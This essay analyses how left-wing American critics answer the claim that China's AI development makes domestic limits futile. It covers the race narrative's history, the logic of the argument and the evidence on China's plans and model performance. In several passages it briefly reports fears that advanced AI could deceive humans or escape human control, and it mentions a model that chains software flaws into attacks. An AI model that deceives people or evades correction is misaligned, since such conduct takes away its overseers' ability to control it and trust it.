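# How Left-Wing Critics of AI Answer the Argument That China Is Building It Too

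## Left-wing opposition to AI and where the China argument came from

The China argument is the claim that because China is also developing artificial intelligence (AI), limiting AI at home is futile or harmful. It comes up most often in the United States, where executives, officials and candidates use it against critics who want AI development stopped, slowed or put under public control. Many of these critics are on the left, though they want different things and do not form a single movement. They include Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, labor unions, environmental groups, research groups such as the AI Now Institute, and writers for progressive magazines.

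The argument usually relies on a race narrative, which describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side will win. The narrative is several years older than ChatGPT, and one of its first prominent uses against regulation concerned face recognition on Facebook.

### What the critics object to and what they ask for

In April 2026 *The Nation*, a progressive magazine, ran a special section on AI. Its opening editorial, vanden Heuvel and Nichols's *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (2026), gives a representative list of the left's objections: the wealth and power of a few technology billionaires, lost jobs, surveillance, and police and military use of AI. The editors granted that AI could help medical research and cybersecurity, but they disputed who should decide what it is for.

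Concerns about energy and water focus on data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI models. The chips use a great deal of electricity, and cooling them often takes water. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, wrote that the rapid and mostly unregulated spread of data centers threatened the country's climate and water security. Sanders shares the worry about loss of human control with some of the scientists who pioneered AI. They fear that the most capable systems will act in ways nobody can correct or stop.

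The critics' demands vary in strength, and the China argument applies differently to each. The mildest are workplace rules, which govern how employers may use AI, such as whether software may watch workers or set their pace. In The American Prospect (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman listed bans on worker surveillance among the campaigns then under way. Such a ban leaves AI companies free to train any model, and it is hard to see how China would gain much from it.

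Regulating the companies themselves goes further, through safety tests before release, privacy law, liability and antitrust. The China argument against these measures is that they add cost and delay, so its strength depends on how much a given rule slows a company down and whether Chinese firms face similar rules.

Public ownership is an unusual case because it changes who owns the computers but not necessarily how many there are. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) criticized a planned federal computing network for researchers, arguing that it would end up renting from the big cloud companies when the government could have built its own machines. A state-run AI program might be slower than a private one, but not necessarily, since the Apollo program was public and moved quickly.

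The remaining three demands would restrict building itself. A data center moratorium is a temporary ban on constructing or expanding data centers, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national one in late March 2026. Computing capacity is a direct input to AI, so the China argument has a concrete basis here. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable models, and it applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The third demand is a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. A ban has no end date, so if China carried on alone, it might eventually have something the United States had permanently given up. Supporters of the ban answer that nobody could control such a system, including its builder, so there would be no advantage to lose. The China argument therefore looks strongest against the ban, although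 the ban's supporters are the critics who most firmly reject the idea of winning.

### From Beijing's plan to the super PACs

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English within two weeks. The plan set a goal of reaching a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030. Governments and markets around the world took notice, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. Americans quickly read the plan as an entry in a race, though how far it was one is disputed.

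The fullest history of what followed is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy. Its author thinks the race is overstated, but the episodes it describes are mostly matters of public record. In 2017 the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

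Mark Zuckerberg made the China argument on April 10, 2018, when he testified to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg offered three principles: explain plainly how companies use data, give people control over it, and leave room for innovation. He gave face recognition as his example of the third. According to the Senate transcript, he accepted that companies should get special consent for it, but said American firms must still be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

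Critics have since slightly oversimplified this exchange. The AI Now Institute reports Zuckerberg as saying that consent requirements create the risk of falling behind, but he endorsed consent and asked for a balance. His private notes, which a news photographer captured on the table, were blunter. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* reproduced his prepared answer to a question about breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

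By 2019 this was Facebook's regular defense. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. David Marcus, who ran its digital currency project, told Congress that if America did not lead in payments, others with very different values would. Democrats also took up the theme, though not for lobbying. Pete Buttigieg warned in the first presidential primary debate that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI, and Andrew Yang said in a later one that America might be losing an AI arms race. Foreign Policy (2019) published a response that accepted Yang's point about China's strengths in AI at the time.

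The narrative became official in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission, whose 15 members were technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote, "We must win the AI competition," and called China's use of AI for surveillance and repression a chilling precedent. They asked for $40 billion in federal research money as a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow.

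Their letter did not argue against regulation, however. It called for privacy-protecting standards and expressed concern that only a few big companies could afford the largest breakthroughs. The commission also held that America could compete with China without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

In October 2022 the Biden administration acted on the security case by restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models, so a country that cannot buy them should fall behind, or at least spend more to keep up. After ChatGPT appeared that November, some officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would hold a lasting advantage, and they began to see the export controls as a way to keep China from getting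 there first.

Two years later, opponents of a California bill used the argument again. The bill, SB 1047, would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Opponents also made other arguments, so it is hard to tell how much the one about China influenced the veto.

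President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hampered American companies and Biden had not considered whether China would do the same. OpenAI's submission that March for the administration's planned AI strategy mentioned China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, it invoked China in every proposal, including those for faster data center construction, more government purchases of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data.

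In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to back candidates who favored its agenda and to oppose policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, Facebook's parent company, started two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. The China argument had been an aside in a Senate hearing seven years earlier, and now rejecting it could hurt a candidate's campaign.

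### Security concern and commercial use

One rough test of whether people believe an argument is whether making it hurts their own interests. Facebook gave up nothing by making the China argument in 2018 and 2019, and the argument might have saved the company from a breakup. The timing also casts doubt on Facebook's sincerity. BuzzFeed News noted that the company began contrasting itself with China only as talk of regulation and antitrust action grew in Washington. Roose (2019), in *The Phony, Self-Serving Patriots of Silicon Valley*, pointed out that Zuckerberg had spent much of the previous decade courting Beijing in the hope of getting Facebook's apps into China. Defenders of IBM and Microsoft had made the same argument about Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.

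Some of the people making the national security argument also had commercial ties. In September 2021 a technology lobby group, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House endangered national security. Former senior defense officials followed with a similarly worded letter. *Politico* later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations connected to or funded by the big technology companies. The national commission handled some of its conflicts more openly. Two commissioners abstained from two chapters of its report over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

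Export controls are a better test of whether people believe the China argument, because they cost American companies sales. Biden's officials imposed them anyway, and Axios reporters who interviewed them found that every background conversation came back to China, which suggests the officials believed it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted tighter ones, while Meta was funding advertisements in 2025 that told Americans they were in an AI race with China. A company that feared Chinese AI above all else might want the chips kept in the United States. Sacks has made a strategic case for selling them to China, arguing that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to build their own, though this policy would also increase chip sales.

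In other cases, conviction and self-interest are hard to separate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for tighter controls on the grounds that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The controls would also hold back his Chinese competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. He may have been cynical, or he may have started the fund because he believed what he wrote.

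Some people have feared falling behind China even though they had little to gain from using that fear against regulation. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was calling for stricter regulation of technology companies in 2019 when he told Roose that he worried about losing ground to China. A reply that deals only with corporate motives doesn't address his worry, because a claim can be true even if a company profits from it.

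### The first replies from the left

One of the early answers came in July 2019, when The Intercept, a left-leaning news site, asked what beating China at AI would mean. It argued that speed itself was the danger, since nobody in a race stops to settle ethical questions. If the contest was over surveillance, the article said, "Second place sounds more than fine." That argument works fairly well against face recognition but less well against other uses of AI, such as cancer detection, which the article mentioned only briefly.

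The organized reply came from the AI Now Institute, then based at New York University. Whittaker, a former Google employee, told Roose in August 2019 that the China story was "a really convenient narrative". She said it drew on nationalism and an old red scare, and implied that regulating, or pausing to think about ethics, meant losing. The institute's annual report that December, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), described tenants, students and workers demanding a halt to risky uses of AI. It also noted that the idea of an "AI arms race" was gaining ground, and identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as its loudest proponents.

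In 2021 Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak opened a series of essays on the subject by arguing that debates over whether American or Chinese abuses are worse excuse both governments. These debates also erase the Chinese people who resist, they wrote, such as gig workers protesting their conditions and citizens arguing over face recognition in their housing blocks. Later critics have often repeated this argument. The three also called for both countries to be held to account, and acknowledged that some concerns about China were legitimate and needed to be separated from bluster. Shorter versions of the argument tend to omit that concession.

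Whittaker and Suchman were harsher later that year, in their American Prospect review of a book on AI that Schmidt had written with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. They saw the book and the commission's report as one campaign, which presented the big companies' computing power as national infrastructure, proposed remedies that enriched those companies, and made them seem too important to regulate or break up. They also argued that AI was oversold, putting its "advances" in quotation marks and saying the book's portrait bore no resemblance to the systems companies were building. Progress since then has made that judgment outdated. It has also divided left-wing critics, some of whom treat AI's powers mainly as marketing, while others want superintelligence banned because they expect someone to build it.

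The AI Now Institute's 2023 paper was the most detailed of these replies. It examined how the argument was used in debates over antitrust, privacy and industrial policy, and its best evidence came from China itself. Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent while American lobbyists were warning that antitrust would hand the lead to Chinese giants. China was also adding data protection rules while an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce was citing the global race against a federal privacy bill. The institute claimed only that China had such rules, not that they were adequate or well enforced, but this was enough to undercut the lobbyists' comparison.

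Between 2019 and 2023 AI Now was mostly defending privacy law, antitrust and bans on particular uses, so it made sense to reply that China regulates its companies too. A national halt to data center construction is a much bigger demand, and Beijing's treatment of Alibaba is no precedent for it.

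## The China argument set out premise by premise

Politicians tend to make the China argument in a sentence or less. On March 25, 2026, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" and "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the idea "China First". He also agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had warned that a moratorium amounted to waving a "surrender flag" to China, as Daly (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*. Fetterman's and Burgum's phrases hint at disloyalty, but all three men rely on the same reasoning. In its strongest form it runs:

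1. The United States and China are in a race whose outcome matters.
2. An American lead is better for people than a Chinese one.
3. Limits at home would cost the United States that lead.
4. No reliable agreement could bind both countries.

Therefore the United States should reject limits at home.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so a critic has to defeat only one. If the outcome does not matter, or if ordinary people fare the same whoever is ahead, then losing the lead matters little. If a limit leaves the lead intact, China is no reason to oppose that limit. If both countries could reliably accept the same limit, the United States could slow down without falling behind. Some demands, though, leave a critic very little choice of which premise to attack.

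The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. They establish that limits have a drawback, but some drawbacks are worth accepting. A defender has to add that losing the lead would be worse than whatever the limits prevent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supplied this step in September 2026, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence. ITIF replied that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will weigh those benefits and risks differently, but would still have to explain how an American ban helps if China goes ahead.

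### What each demand has to overcome

A union that wants to ban software for timing workers' breaks has to refute only the premise that such a rule would do strategic harm, and can accept the other three. A defender of the China argument might reply that using AI matters as well as inventing it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists domestic adoption as one of four fronts, alongside the intelligence of the models, their distribution abroad and political stability. On that view, a rule that kept AI out of whole occupations would do some strategic harm, but a rule about break times would do almost none.

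The dispute over safety tests and liability is about how much delay is too much. Fox News reported that Fetterman accepts "appropriate guardrails", so he opposes only limits that he thinks would let China win. Public ownership raises the same question, unless its advocates also want less built.

The moratorium is harder to defend against the objection that it would slow the United States down. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection against higher electricity bills, and a guarantee that workers share the economic gains. The moratorium has no fixed end date, and Congress could take years. The bill would also bar exports of AI hardware to countries without similar rules, which might slow China too. When reporters asked Sanders about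 China, he responded to the premise about agreement, saying that "in a sane world" the leaders of the two countries would sit down together.

That answer supports conditional limits better than unilateral ones. Even if China would probably sign an agreement, a moratorium that begins before China signs is still unilateral. Supporters of such a moratorium must also argue either that going first would make an agreement more likely or that waiting for one is too dangerous.

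Supporters of the superintelligence ban have the fewest ways to answer the China argument. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, so a system could qualify on its destructive power alone. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the capacity to deceive humans. This could affect ordinary frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception and that the picture today "is totally different". Supporters can therefore hardly claim that the bill has no downside. Their remaining replies are that superintelligence is uncontrollable,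 which challenges the first two premises, and that China would agree to stop too.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to prefer law to promises, but it does not address what China would do. The bill comes closer to an answer because it would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence.

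### Futility, danger and standards

People who make the China argument often combine three claims that call for different replies.

One premise is that limits are futile because somebody will build the technology anyway. Warner said it was "a ridiculous premise" that "we're going to stuff this back into the bottle, this genie", Deseret News (2026) reported. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank in Washington State, likewise said that AI development will continue "with or without US involvement". This premise does not require China to be hostile, since any capable country could build the technology. It works well against critics who want nobody to have superintelligence, but it fails against those worried about local harms, such as higher electricity bills in Virginia, which a data center in Inner Mongolia would not cause.

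The danger claim is that a hostile state will have the technology and use it. This is a reason to build AI, whereas the futility claim is only a reason not to bother with limits. The two can seem to conflict, because the futility claim implies that American limits change nothing and the danger claim implies that they change a great deal. They are compatible if the speaker means that limits cannot affect whether advanced AI exists but can affect who has it first. ITIF made both claims in one sentence, saying that the ban would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" because China would not stop when the United States did. Critics still have to answer both, because showing that a limit would achieve something at home does not rule out the danger from abroad.

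The third claim is that whoever leads will set the standards. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use everywhere. This counts in America's favor only if its government wants such rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). More than 20 mostly European governments had called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A country can use its lead to keep others from writing rules, so the standards claim depends heavily on who governs the leading country.

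Trump's speech also changed the premise about agreement. People usually argue that China would cheat or that inspectors could not catch it, but Trump objected to international control itself. A US refusal to negotiate would prevent an agreement, but it would not show whether China would have kept one. His position was less absolute in practice. He was about to host Xi Jinping, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for steps it then took toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

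### The security case at its strongest

Aschenbrenner's 2024 treatise, *Situational Awareness*, made a version of the danger claim by comparing the work in Silicon Valley to the race for the atomic bomb. He expected superintelligence soon and thought American economic and military supremacy would rest on it. If the first country to get a technology gains decisive power over the others, coming second by a few months could be as bad as coming second by ten years. Trump put the same idea more simply at the UN when he said, "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

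Anthropic's version of the argument, in a paper from May 2026, describes a continuing contest for advantage and does not depend on a decisive moment. Anthropic warns there that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. The argument begins with repression, for which authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Those people can refuse or be too few, and powerful AI might do the work without them. The military concern is that a government could put a new capability into use within weeks. Anthropic's example is its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and link them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first government with access to it.

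The paper also argues that a lead makes caution easier. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country well ahead can take its time, and Anthropic thinks it would also have more influence in safety talks with China. This gives people who fear AI itself a reason to want an American lead. But the argument holds only if the United States is willing to give up some of that lead to be cautious, and a government that treats every delay as a defeat would not do that.

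Amodei is willing to slow AI development, but he argued in September that democracies can do so only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". If American companies are twelve months ahead and a safety rule delays them by three, they are still nine months ahead. In May Anthropic put the American lead at no less than several months, and thought tighter export controls and action against copying could secure one of 12 to 24 months. On those figures, American companies could spend a few weeks on testing and stay ahead. They would probably lose their lead during a construction halt lasting years, and would lose it under a permanent ban unless China stopped too. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic also says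 Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, slower American progress would slow them as well.

Amodei, one of the most prominent people making the security case, rejects the conclusion as stated above. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But in the same essay he asked for legislation with compulsory testing, outside evaluators working in the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He does not fully accept the premise about agreement either. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reported that he wanted talks modeled on arms limitation. His version of the argument weighs heavily against the moratorium and the ban, but it allows a good deal of regulation.

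Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in, how large it has to be or how it would produce military domination. He also sees a contradiction, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control and yet assumes China could use it as an obedient weapon. He is only partly right about the contradiction, because Amodei considers both outcomes. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that, *even if* they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. The problem is more serious for the American side, since a lead in systems that nobody can control would not protect anyone.

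### The reply from motive

The most common reply on the left is to point to the interests of the people making the argument rather than dispute its premises. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in August 2026, calls the story of an existential contest with China a "convenient shield" against efforts to rein in the industry. Its opening example is Aschenbrenner, whose $45 billion AI hedge fund had just collapsed. Sanders made a related point when he announced the moratorium. NOTUS reported that he asked why Congress had been so slow to act on AI and suggested that "$150 million and more" in campaign contributions and super PAC money might have something to do with it.

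Sanders was explaining how Congress behaves, and money is relevant evidence for that. Jacobin's charge is about whether to believe the China argument, and motive is less useful for deciding that. If a company's lobbyist warns that a bill would let China win, the warning is evidence for that claim only to the extent that the lobbyist would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false. If the lobbyist would say the same thing either way, the warning gives listeners no reason to believe the claim more or less than they did before. Aschenbrenner's fund collapsed, but its performance does not determine whether his forecast about China is right.

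Motive can also explain why a claim seems better supported than it is. Ten trade groups repeating a warning may amount to one source if the same companies fund them all. Motive can suggest where to look for inconsistency, as in the industry's resistance to export controls, but the industry could be inconsistent and still be right about what China's government would do with a lead.

Events in 2026 made the alibi theory harder to apply, because an industry that wanted only an excuse to avoid regulation would not be expected to call for a slowdown or oversight. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Jensen Huang,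 the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown, and Trump called the existential threat a "hoax". Amodei and Altman were due to brief the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech there, so Trump was using the race narrative against oversight that the heads of two leading AI companies were requesting. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used the China argument directly against one of those companies.

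The slowdown proposals also have possible commercial explanations. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leading company may have less to fear from a slowdown than its competitors do. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. In China, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made much the same accusation about Amodei's proposed restrictions on Chinese AI. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing has an obvious interest in discrediting export controls.

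If commercial interest can explain both a call to race and a call to slow down, we can't use it to decide which is right. Suspicion of the companies is most useful where they are the main source of evidence, as they are on how long a safety rule would delay them or how much a data center moratorium would cost. But there is plenty of evidence from outside Silicon Valley about whether Beijing is racing at all.

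## Whether the United States and China are in a race

People who say the United States and China are in an AI race may mean any of four things, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Two countries are rivals when each wants to be the stronger and treats the other's gains as a problem. In commercial competition, companies want the same customers, and several can prosper at once. A race, strictly speaking, has a shared goal and a finish line, and the first to arrive gets something the second does not. In an arms race, each side's buildup drives the other's, with or without a finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept adding warheads long after either could have destroyed the other.

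Different versions of the China argument depend on different meanings of "race". Aschenbrenner's requires a race in the strict sense, with a finish line, while Anthropic's requires only a rivalry in which AI is a source of power. A critic who shows that there is no finish line has therefore answered Aschenbrenner's argument but little of Anthropic's.

### "ChatGPT versus robots"

The left's plainest denial that the two countries are racing is Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), which the environmental group published in July while campaigning for a national data center moratorium. The group argues that American companies are pursuing AGI through large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while Chinese developers mainly want to put AI into products. "It's ChatGPT versus robots," it writes. On this view, the two countries are not racing because their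 goals differ, and China's own chatbots are incidental to what it wants from AI. The group expects both approaches to leave most people with less power and less work, and does not hold China up as a model.

Some proposed data centers would use up to five gigawatts, and the group also argued that the United States "requires" them only because its companies are chasing AGI. If that were right, supporters of a moratorium could dismiss the China argument without showing that Beijing would agree to anything. But putting AI into every factory and phone also takes a lot of computing, so giving up on AGI would not remove the demand for data centers.

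Two mistakes weaken the article's case. It defines AGI as computers that mimic human consciousness, but the companies mean AI that can do people's intellectual work, which a Chinese company could want without any interest in consciousness. The article also claims that the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released its Kimi K3 model five days earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot claimed only that the model was comparable to the best American ones. British and American government testers soon found that it was well behind them at hacking. The article's claim of Chinese superiority also works against Food & Water Watch's own argument, because a country is unlikely to build the world's best language model as a sideline.

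### China's plans and spending

Chinese planning documents give the group better support. Transformer reported that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ initiative, it aims to spread a technology through many industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that a country can benefit from enormously without having been the first to develop them.

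The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that Transformer considers cautious. The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale Law School, explains in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that *tongyong*, the word for "general" in the Chinese term for AGI, suggests something in wide use. A Chinese official who uses the term may mean a machine that rivals the human mind, or software that works in many trades. The plan does not show that Beijing is uninterested in AGI, but it promises only to explore paths toward it, which is much less than a crash program.

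A government that had such a program might keep it out of a public plan. A partial check is Transformer's observation that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. This counts against Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". It counts less against a race in general, because Washington has not centralized American computing power either. Private companies are pursuing AGI in the United States, and they could do the same in China.

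Spending supports the same conclusion as the plans, but it is harder to interpret. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, far more than China's. However, private investment excludes state money, and a comparison of start-ups leaves out companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for AI from their other businesses.

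Low spending can also mean that a country lacks money or chips rather than ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China instead plays to its strengths in industry, sector-specific data and mid-level engineers. If these constraints explain China's strategy, the strategy could change when they do. Investors have already become more generous. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing center, noted that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in mid-July.

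### Scholars who reject the single finish line

Some people well outside the left also think the race narrative is wrong. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the Trump administration was mistaken to treat AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He divides the competition into areas, including the best models, computing infrastructure, worldwide technical standards, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines.

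This resembles Food & Water Watch's two finish lines, but Kahl draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the United States must prepare for a longer competition while working with China on shared risks. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre counted "at least five distinct AI races", including races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the economy, and warned that being first to AGI would not be enough. If a left-wing critic cites Kahl's title against the China argument, a defender will probably cite the five races in reply.

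Kahl's view also fits some of the administration's statements. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, as Lawfare reported. Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Officials who talk this way want American products in use everywhere, much as Chinese AI companies want theirs to be. Trump has since made superintelligence the prize, but when Washington defines victory as adoption, the two countries do share a goal, though neither can achieve it permanently because customers can always switch.

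### What Chinese companies are building

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. Their statements are the most direct evidence against the claim that only Americans are pursuing it, though the three may not all mean the same thing by AGI. Several leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Zhu also doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI.

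Their view complicates "ChatGPT versus robots". If Zhu is right, China's interest in robots may reflect another route to AGI, so the same factory robot could be evidence for either interpretation.

Chinese work on language models is also too ambitious to be a side project. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai designed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Many other Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs.

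Many of these labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). In early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models from many companies, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily. The Chinese companies are doing well in this commercial competition, which requires no contest between governments. Many of their customers are American firms looking for a cheaper product.

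### The gap between the best models

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, in December.

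China also seemed to be catching up at hacking. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026), that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones are less exact than they look. Models improve in jumps, so a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can count from the American model just above it, count from the one just below, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. These methods can give noticeably different answers for the same model.

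Scores vary even more. Stanford's index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and described the gap as effectively closed. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributed the drop largely to Z.ai and Moonshot. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate was around 3%. In early December, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

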